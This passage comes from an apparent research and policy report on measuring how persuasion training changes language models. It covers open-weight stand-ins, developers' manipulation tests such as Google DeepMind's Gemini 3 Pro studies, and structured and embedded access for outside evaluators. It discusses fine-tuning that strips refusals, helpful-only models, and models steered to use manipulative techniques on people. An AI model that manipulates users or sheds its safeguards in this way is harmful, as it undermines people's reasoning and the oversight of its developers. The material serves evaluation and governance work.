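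The formula for $\hat{E}_{C,\text{trained}}$ accounts for this difference in starting level, but not for how that difference affects the gain. A developer's post-training may already have taught the model what persuasion training would teach, or made its replies too uniform for selection to help much.

Researchers can test this without access to any closed model by giving the same persuasion training to two versions of one open-weight model: the developer's finished chat version and the base model with simple conversational tuning. If the finished version gains much less, post-training rather than closed weights probably explains the smaller gains in commercial models. With a standard deviation of 16 points, detecting a 1.7 pp difference between the two gains takes about 2,800 people in each of four groups, which costs roughly $33,000 at $3 per person.

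### Choosing and training a stand-in

Epoch AI's May 2026 table is a useful starting point, though a group should check for newer models. Epoch AI classes the licences of all the open-weight models listed here as unrestricted.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
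| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (closed, for comparison) | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed, for comparison) | April 2025 | 137.6 |

Most of the confidence intervals are around 10 points wide, so a difference of 1 or 2 points is no reason to prefer one model over another. The developer's chat version is usually the better choice, because the closed model has had similar post-training. A base model with simple tuning is better for studying the effect of size, but its gains are more likely to be too large.

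A model's size determines how much hardware is needed to train it. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single chip. Chang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model on one graphics card in at most four hours. Qwen3-235B takes up 470 gigabytes, so six chips with 80 gigabytes each would only just hold it. Training requires additional memory, though low-rank adaptation saves much of it.

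A group without such machines can rent chips by the hour and run the training itself, which gives it full control but takes engineering skill. It can also pay a company to run the training. Before choosing a company, the group should check whether it can download the trained weights, save checkpoints and set the rank of the adaptation, and whether the company's usage policy allows political persuasion. If the weights stay with the company, the study again depends on a provider that can withdraw the model.

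The trained and untrained versions should run on the same machines with the same software. *How far behind are open models* warns that third-party hosting may lower open models' scores. If the group runs the trained model itself but uses a third-party host for the untrained one, part of the apparent gain from training could come from the difference in hosting.

One stand-in is not enough to show how much the gain varies between models. Suppose four models from different families gain 1, 2, 2 and 3 pp from the same training. The average gain $\bar{G}$ is 2 pp, with a standard deviation $s_G$ of 0.82. For a fifth model of the same kind, the 95% prediction interval is

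$$\bar{G} \pm t\,s_G\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{4}},$$

where $t = 3.18$ for four observations. It runs from −0.9 to 4.9 pp, even though all four models improved. The calculation also treats the closed model as a typical member of the group, which the reward-model result gives reason to doubt.

### What to report

To judge whether results from the stand-in apply to the closed model, readers need to know how the two compare before training. The group should test both in the same experiment, with the same prompt, issues and participant pool, and report both effects with their dates and exact model versions. If the untrained stand-in has an effect of 6 percentage points and the closed model 12, readers have more reason to be cautious about applying the results than if both have an effect of 11.

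The report should also include the compliance rate, the number of checkable claims per conversation and the accuracy of those claims, both before and after training. These figures help show where a gain came from. If it came from raising compliance from 80% to 100%, a closed model that already complies cannot repeat it. If the trained model gains by making 20 claims instead of 8, a closed model that already makes 25 may improve less from the same training.

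Readers need to know which version of the model the researchers started from, where the training examples came from, how many there were, how the researchers selected them, the training method and its settings, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The paper should also report results for every stand-in, including those that didn't improve. Publishing the dataset and trained weights would make the study easier to repeat but also give others a persuasive model. Giving vetted researchers access on request is a reasonable compromise.

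### Which claims a stand-in supports

A well-run experiment on an open-weight model can show that a training method works on at least one language model. If the method works on several models from different families, including finished chat versions, researchers can reasonably expect some gain in a closed model too. The size of that gain is uncertain, but existing data suggest it would be smaller than in the open models.

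The trained stand-in's score is not a lower bound for the closed model, because the earlier lower-bound argument applies only to different methods tried on the same model. It also isn't reassuring if training fails to improve the stand-in. SFT did little for Llama in the 2025 study, but it might do more for GPT-6 Astra, or for the same Llama with better data.

Researchers can use a stand-in to show what other people can already do. If a trained open-weight model is as persuasive as a closed model under the same conditions, anyone with the weights and the training data can reach that level, and refusing to let customers train the closed model doesn't prevent it. Researchers can measure both models' effects directly, so they don't have to assume anything about how the closed model would respond to training.

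## Reading the developers' own persuasion tests

Developers can train their newest models to persuade, switch off the safeguards and test the result on people, which outside researchers cannot do. Little of what developers publish comes close to this. The most detailed known test, by Google DeepMind, had 10,101 participants, but it relied on prompts and describes no persuasion training. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. xAI has assessed its model for manipulation, but the method and result are unconfirmed. Everything about how Anthropic and Meta treat the subject is also unconfirmed.

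In their safety frameworks, the companies list the dangerous abilities they look for and what they commit to doing if they find one. They publish test results in system cards (also called model cards), the safety reports that accompany new models.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. A model reached the highest risk level for persuasion if it could create content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on it, according to the text Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer tracks persuasion.

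OpenAI gives two reasons for not tracking persuasion under its framework. The first is that the framework now covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion does not fit these criteria but doesn't specify which ones it fails. The second reason is that many of the problems, OpenAI argues, need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where AI content came from. In the meantime, it relies on its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

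The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, since most of the opinion change in the experiments described earlier faded within months. The requirement that harm be measurable is less of an obstacle because researchers routinely measure opinion change, although nobody has shown how many points of change would lead to severe harm.

These reasons explain why OpenAI doesn't track persuasion, but not why it left persuasion out of its research categories. Those categories cover abilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI promises to develop tests for them and share summaries where feasible. They include nuclear risk, even though OpenAI says nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting. OpenAI says it continues to study its models' persuasive abilities, but it doesn't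 commit in the framework to publishing its findings.

The change also affects how thoroughly OpenAI has to test. For tracked risks, it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available software around the model. It gives fine-tuning as an example of an additional step for models whose weights it plans to release. So even if persuasion were still tracked, the framework would not clearly require OpenAI to train a closed model to persuade as part of its testing.

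OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks and defines it mainly through uses such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but for manipulation it sets no risk levels and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

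This may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. It is unconfirmed whether a new version is out or whether it includes persuasion again.

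### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. This is one of the company's critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

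The company calls this threshold exploratory and gives no figure for it. A lower alert threshold is meant to flag that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 introduced levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though not for manipulation. Google DeepMind argues against costly security measures for a manipulative model's weights because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

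Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe the science as immature. In response, Google DeepMind tests for manipulation before release and revises its methods as it goes, while OpenAI mostly watches for misuse after release.

xAI is closer to Google DeepMind on paper. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation under the company's own framework, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

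### What the latest reports contain

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is the most recent Google document with a known manipulation result. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* followed in February 2026. Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model, and Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares it with reports from other companies.

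In the table, "unconfirmed" does not mean "not tested". The company may well have run a test and published it.

| Report | Who was persuaded | Safeguards | Persuasion training | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro framework report, November 2025 | 610 people in the UK; simulated users in a separate test of behaviour | Not stated | None described | One-sided flashcards; Gemini 2.5 Pro | Beat the cards on most measures; no significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
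| Google: Gemini 3 Pro study, March 2026 | 10,101 people in the UK, US and India | Unconfirmed | None described | One-sided flip cards | Beat the cards on most measures in policy and finance; mixed in health |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro card, February 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | Manipulation assessed; audience unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
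| OpenAI: 2026 system cards | Unconfirmed; the Preparedness Framework requires no test | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic: 2026 system cards | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta: Muse Spark report | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Google DeepMind's test on 10,101 people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro covering public policy, finance and health. The studies had 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The researchers define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

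Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or stated a preference between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

- With explicit steering, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
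- With non-explicit steering, it had the same kind of goal, but its instructions did not mention manipulative techniques and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, participants read flip cards that favoured one side and did not talk with a model.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and faced two decisions. The first was whether to do something free, such as sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. The second was whether to put part of a real-money bonus towards a cause, an investment or a supplement. Participants learned in a debriefing that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

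The control condition makes these results hard to compare with those of other persuasion studies, because the cards are also meant to persuade. If the cards moved people 5 points and the chatbot moved them 9, the measured effect would be 4 points, whereas with a neutral control group it would be 9. The design measures how much more a conversation persuades people than one-sided reading does.

The researchers also turned each outcome into a yes or no. Participants who started neutral or on the assigned side counted as "strengthened" if they moved further towards it. Those who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 could therefore count as flipped, but someone who moved from 5 to 45 could not.

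The paper reports the effects as odds ratios. If a share $p_1$ of people change their minds after talking with the model and a share $p_0$ after reading the cards, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

An odds ratio of 2 can mean an increase from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 67%, so readers can't tell the size of the effect without knowing the control group's share.

| Subject | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Free commitment | Money |
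|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards; explicit steering did best | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | Both beat the cards |
| Health | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards | Explicit steering beat both other conditions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

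A conversation with Gemini 3 Pro was often more persuasive than the cards. But in health, it did not detectably increase how much money people spent or how much advice they sought, even where it changed their beliefs.

In the policy conversations, a second language model checked each reply for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering, where the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative behaviour does not consistently predict its success. Rates of manipulative techniques were also higher in conversations with simulated users than in those with real participants.

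The researchers found differences between countries, mainly between India and the other two, and warn against generalising from one region to another. But these comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show that people in India responded differently overall, without showing whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards was different there.

### Questions for judging a developer's test

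Samadi suggests that system cards should let an outside reader follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the precautions and the remaining risk. These questions help check the first steps of that reasoning for persuasion.

- **Which version did the company test?** A result for an earlier version may not apply to the one on sale.
- **Did real people take part, and how many talked with each model?**
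- **What did the control group do?** Reading arguments and chatting about travel are very different baselines.
- **How large was the effect?** "Statistically significant" is not a size, and neither is an odds ratio without the control group's figure.
- **Were the safeguards off, and how often did the model comply?**
- **Did the testers try anything besides prompts, such as persuasion training or selection among replies?**
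- **If the company found no difference, how large a difference could it have missed?**
- **How long did the effect last?**
- **What result would have crossed the company's threshold?** If it gives no figure, readers can't check the verdict.

### The Gemini 3 Pro report as an example

Google DeepMind answers several of these questions well in its November 2025 report. It tested the final version of Gemini 3 Pro on real people, measured decisions as well as opinions, and named the earlier model it used for comparison. It instructed the model to persuade people and gave it manipulative techniques as an option. This is a more serious attempt to bring out the model's persuasive ability than only asking it to be helpful.

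The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker. The company found no significant difference between the models and summarised this as "no significant uplift versus prior models". Of the study's 610 participants, 421 talked with a chatbot and 189 read cards. The report gives these numbers "for each model", so it is unclear whether 421 people talked with each model or the 421 were split between the two.

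Suppose that each model had 421 and that about half the people in each group changed their minds. For an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, the shares would have to differ by about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{421}} \approx 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. If the models shared the participants equally, the figure rises to about 14. If separate measures for strengthened and flipped beliefs each use only some of the participants, as in the later study, the test is weaker still. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be noticeably more persuasive than its predecessor without this study detecting it. Google DeepMind did find that the newer model used manipulative techniques more often, both with and without instructions to persuade.

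The report gives no compliance rate and describes no follow-up survey. It also describes no persuasion training, so the result is a lower bound on the model's persuasive ability. Outside testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and rarely got overtly harmful replies, but this shows how readily the model produces such replies rather than how persuasive it can be.

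Google DeepMind concludes that Gemini 3 Pro did not come near the company's alert thresholds, but it doesn't publish the thresholds for manipulation. The results support the claim that the model, when told to manipulate, persuades people more effectively than one-sided cards on most measures. The claim that the model stays below the critical level depends on the company's judgement of how much persuasion would cause severe harm.

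### Whether developers have good reasons to test less

OpenAI has a point that the harm from influence operations depends on how many people they reach, who runs them and whether platforms notice, and a laboratory conversation measures none of this. A company that finds and bans the accounts behind these operations may prevent more harm than one that publishes a precise estimate of its model's persuasiveness. But monitoring works only while the company controls access to the model, so it can't stop someone who has stolen the weights. It also doesn't show how much damage undetected campaigns could do.

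The lack of a clear threshold is also a problem, but a company can measure and publish a persuasive effect without first deciding how large an effect would be unacceptable. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they have to infer it from small changes in belief and behaviour. Biology has a similar gap. Google DeepMind runs biology tests even though it acknowledges that their link to real-world biological risk is an open question.

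Critics immediately objected to OpenAI's change. Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion needs a response from society but thinks OpenAI should still treat it as a risk, at least as a research category. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned from one below its "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Persuasion is not a tracked capability, so training that made a model much more persuasive would not by itself count as such an increase.

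The limits on outside access strengthen the critics' case. A university can test a prompted model on people, but as far as is known, only the developer can train its newest closed model to persuade and then test the result.

Google DeepMind leaves the same test undone. The company includes security measures in its framework because someone who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards, and it acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them. Yet it describes no persuasion training in either of its Gemini 3 Pro tests.

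Cost is a poor reason not to try, since payments to participants would come to about $21,000 on the earlier estimate and OpenAI has already done comparable worst-case training for biology and cybersecurity. The company could publish an outline of the method, the compliance rates and the two effects while keeping the trained weights and the conversations private. Doing this once for each major generation of models would be reasonable, even without an agreed threshold.

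## Arranging deeper access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator could measure how persuasion training changes a closed model without holding the weights. The developer would train a copy on the evaluator's dialogues, keep it on its own machines, and let the study's participants talk to it. No developer is known to have agreed to this. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a model's weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to bring outside evaluators into the company. Neither is known to have led to a test of persuasion.

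### From the public interface to the weights

Structured access is the usual name for access that goes beyond a public interface but stops short of published weights. *Structured access* (2022) describes a cloud service that lets approved researchers do more with a model than customers can, provided they share nothing that would help others rebuild it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, propose giving researchers the minimum access their work requires, which for persuasion research depends on the question being studied.

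| Access | What the evaluator can do | Persuasion question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Prompt the model as sold | How persuasive is the product with a good prompt? |
| Higher limits, fixed version | Hold many thousands of conversations with one unchanging model | Does a method add a small gain, and can a second team find it again? |
| Earlier versions | Test copies saved during training | How much did the developer's post-training add? |
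| Model without safeguards | Prompt a version that hardly ever refuses | How persuasive is the model where the product won't argue? |
| Reply probabilities | See how likely the model was to write a given text | Does the model already write the kind of reply that changes minds? |
| Training on the evaluator's data | Have the developer fine-tune a copy | How much does persuasion training add? |
| Inspection of internals | Read and alter the activity inside the network | What happens inside the model when it makes a false claim? |
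| Full weights | All of this on the evaluator's own machines | The same questions, without a provider that can end the study |

Deeper access doesn't help with every question. An evaluator who wants to know how persuasive a product is, for example, should test the product itself by prompting it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats prompting as the minimum access an auditor needs, and points out that the results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice.

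Higher usage limits matter because choosing the best of 20 replies in each of seven turns, for a group of 8,900 people like those in the 2025 study, takes about 1.25 million replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists very low limits among the obstacles evaluators face, along with models that change during a test and providers that substitute weaker versions at busy times without notice. Such a substitution could easily hide a gain as small as the 0.63 percentage points from selecting the best replies.

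A version without safeguards, often called a helpful-only model, would let the evaluator directly measure the effect at full compliance, even on topics where the ordinary version mostly refuses to argue, as GPT-5.2 does with conspiracy theories. Because the two versions might differ in more than their refusals, the evaluator should also compare them on a topic where the ordinary version already complies, such as road charges. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that developers can offer a helpful-only model through an interface without giving researchers the weights.

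Reply probabilities would show how far a model's own writing is from writing that has persuaded people. For a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens to a conversation $x$, the average log-probability is

$$\bar{\ell}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model's own replies have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 61%, while replies that changed people's minds average −2.0, or 14%. The model rarely writes like that unprompted, so selecting among its samples would seldom find such a reply, and training on the successful replies could change the model a good deal. If they averaged −0.6, training would probably add less. The average is only a hint, since a low value may reflect spelling or tone instead of the argument.

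Training on the evaluator's own data is the first level of access that lets evaluators measure the gain from fine-tuning directly. Evaluators have wanted it for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reports that when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the evaluation group METR began, tested GPT-4 before release, it said it would need to do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish training on custom data from training with a custom loss. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues needs only custom data, but repeating Dalmiere and colleagues' preference training would also need a custom loss, unless the developer already offers the squared loss it uses.

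Inspecting a model's internals would help test AISI's suggestion that false claims appear when the model runs out of reliable facts. Charnock and colleagues describe tools that look for internal patterns associated with lying or honesty. If the pattern for lying appeared whenever a model invented a statistic, AISI's explanation would be less convincing. The tools can't show how many people the model would persuade, though.

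The usual labels for these levels are unreliable because papers classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count it as part of white-box access, meaning access to a system's inner workings. Charnock and colleagues put training on custom data in an intermediate "grey-box" category, and *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning "outside the box", with documents and source code. An evaluator who needs to train a model should get that permission in writing, whatever the level of access is called.

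### The case for restricting access

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, sometimes without the customer intending it. Screening the training file gives limited protection. A filter for violence or hate would not have caught the insecure code or the number lists in the earlier experiments. A company that sells fine-tuning to everyone has to rely on such filters, because it can't investigate every customer.

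A model trained to persuade is also easy to misuse. Someone with a persuasive chatbot can use it the same day, without the laboratory that making a pathogen requires. The training data are dangerous too, because anyone who obtains thousands of successful dialogues can try training an open-weight model on them. Charnock and colleagues accept that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with an attack, and that a careless one could leak fine-tuning data or ways around the safeguards.

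Developers also have a commercial reason for caution. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a developer's model, which is why *Structured access* suggested quotas on queries. The probabilities a model assigns to possible replies can reveal parts of its architecture. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that, resources aside, stronger access generally brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators working inside their companies could take secrets to rivals.

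Supporting outside evaluators takes skilled people away from other work. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that Anthropic said collaborating with METR required "significant science and engineering support". A commenter there, apparently with inside knowledge, describes how hard it was to keep a model running under access controls while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems and contacts were changing on both sides. Testing for persuasion also takes time away from testing for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a developer that considers persuasion the lesser danger can reasonably leave it until last.

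The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accordingly supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to the work of internal teams.

### Which reasons apply to vetted evaluators

The argument about safeguards is strong against public access but much weaker against access for a vetted team, because the developer knows who the evaluators are, can read their training file, and can delete the trained copy afterwards. A thief might still find that copy on the company's machines, but anyone who can reach it can probably also reach the original and, with suitable data, train it to be persuasive.

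Misuse by the evaluators is harder to rule out. A developer detects misuse by logging what people do with a model, but evaluators may want logging switched off so that the developer can't adapt the model to their tests. Logging conversations is less of a problem for a persuasion study than for most tests, because the study measures what participants think afterwards.

The risk that evaluators will copy the model is a poor reason to refuse this kind of study. With the message lengths assumed earlier, 3,500 conversations produce about 6 million tokens of replies, which any customer could have bought for about $90 at OpenAI's 2024 price for a tuned GPT-4o. Copying is a stronger objection to sharing reply probabilities or internals, but measuring the gain from training requires neither. Researchers can also inspect a model's internals without receiving its weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents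 a service for doing this remotely with open-weight models, though a closed model would need protection against users trying to reconstruct it.

Reuters reports that two measures are under discussion to protect secrets that evaluators might remember. Company staff would watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. The second measure could make it harder to find evaluators, since Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very limited.

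The cost of support is at least as much of a concern for vetted access as for public access, because each arrangement is partly custom. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a single liaison at the company. The commenter on METR's work proposes a simpler rule, that one person at METR should get access to any model that at least ten people at the company can use. Hosted fine-tuning used to automate most of what a persuasion study needs, so OpenAI's engineers may have to do more of that work by hand as the company winds the service down.

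Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could already offer the intermediate level, which includes fine-tuning, without significant security risk, largely by using safeguards from other industries. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how each form of access affects the risk of theft as an open research question. In *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, written for the think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recommend that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. On the present evidence, the safety reasons justify keeping strangers from training the newest models, but not refusing a vetted team one supervised training job. The serious objections that remain are cost and priority.

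### What existing arrangements allow

| Arrangement | Does it cover persuasion? | Does it include fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, in its own research | Unconfirmed for the newest closed models |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Named as an example, without a guaranteed right for outsiders |
| European Commission's powers | Yes, where it amounts to a systemic risk | Not named, but access to the weights would make it possible |
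| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The UK institute both studies persuasion and tests models before release. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it and its American counterpart several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. That access was for testing safeguards, whereas the researchers in the institute's 2025 persuasion study used the closed models unmodified. Access can also be brief, as when the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

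The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. They must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the relevant misusers would, and the code lists fine-tuning as one method. A company that expects someone to steal and retrain its model would therefore find it hard to justify testing persuasion with prompts alone.

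The code gives outsiders less certainty. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this if the model is no riskier than an earlier one or if an early search finds nobody qualified. Evaluators must get "adequate" access, but the code doesn't say when that includes training. Charnock and colleagues think the minimum includes a version of the model without safeguards. They place fine-tuning one level higher, at the current state of the art, but concede that the code is open to interpretation.

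The European Commission can go further. Its *Article 92* sets out when the AI Office may evaluate a model, including to investigate systemic risks across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the weights, the right to inspect and modify the system while it runs, and any access the provider's employees have. The Commission can also have logging switched off. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Uuk had asked for an explicit right to versions without safeguards. The final article doesn't mention them, though employee-level access would presumably include them where they exist.

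A university can't use these powers itself, but its researchers could apply to become the Commission's independent experts. The Commission has to consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which may favour academics over firms that work for the developers. The findings might not be published, because the regulation's articles on evaluations don't include the duty to publish summaries that Uuk asked for. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has used these powers yet, to evaluate persuasion or anything else.

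Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match the commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it, while a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

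On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that they are getting less than the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

These evaluators mostly have priorities other than persuasion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers models that covertly work against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but the pilot was about the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Employee-like access could well include a training job, but somebody would still have to ask for one on persuasion.

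### A sealed copy, step by step

Suppose a university group wants to know how fine-tuning on its 9,000 persuasive dialogues would change a developer's newest model. The group and the developer first sign a contract that specifies the model version, the training settings, the dates and the right to publish. The developer can stop the project at this stage by declining, and outside the Commission's powers there is no known way to overrule that refusal.

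The group then supplies the dialogues. Its ethics committee can block this if the people in the dialogues never agreed to such use, and the developer's safety staff can reject the file. Both sides should keep a hash of the final version so they can later prove which data the developer received. A hash is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it.

The developer trains two copies on its own machines, one on the persuasive dialogues and one, for comparison, on an equal number of neutral ones. Because a developer may prefer the study to find a small effect, the group needs a way to check the work. It could add to each training file a few dozen harmless examples that teach the copy to answer a nonsense question with a made-up word, different for each copy. Asking the question would then confirm that training took place and, throughout the experiment, that participants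 are talking to the right copy.

The made-up words don't prove that the developer trained the model well. To check that, the group should choose the settings, see the training loss and receive several checkpoints, ideally with an embedded evaluator watching. The developer's safety staff could still withhold the persuasive copy if it refuses too few requests. The contract should prohibit this, since only the study's participants will use the copy.

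Next, the software randomly assigns participants to the original model, one of the two copies, or a neutral conversation. With 3,500 people for each model and 1,000 in the control group, paying participants $3 each comes to $34,500. On the earlier assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two copies would be about ±0.7 percentage points. The ethics committee can refuse or halt the experiment, and the developer can switch the models off, so both should agree in advance on what would justify stopping.

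The developer will probably see the conversations, because they run on its machines, and participants need to consent to that. The developer should not receive the participants' opinion ratings, since neither side should leave the study with the data to build a more persuasive commercial product. The group can hold the ratings separately and delete them on an agreed date.

Under the EU code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. That may be enough for training, checks and the main experiment if recruitment goes quickly, but a week would barely cover the preparation. A follow-up survey a month later needs only the participants, so the developer could delete the copies before then. Keeping them sealed for another six months would let a second team repeat the result, but it would also leave more time for someone to steal them.

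A finished study is most likely to run into problems at publication. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Most university groups would count as new. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve the full text, though it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

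The contract should list in advance the results that the developer can't treat as confidential: the persuasive effect of each version with its confidence interval, the compliance rates, and the accuracy of the claims. The developer could have a fixed period to comment. For outside tests of models already on sale, the EU code limits delays to 30 business days except in unusual cases, and the contract could reasonably use the same rule. The dialogues and trained weights would stay private.

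Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used. The group should publish these details with the results, including anything it requested that the developer refused.
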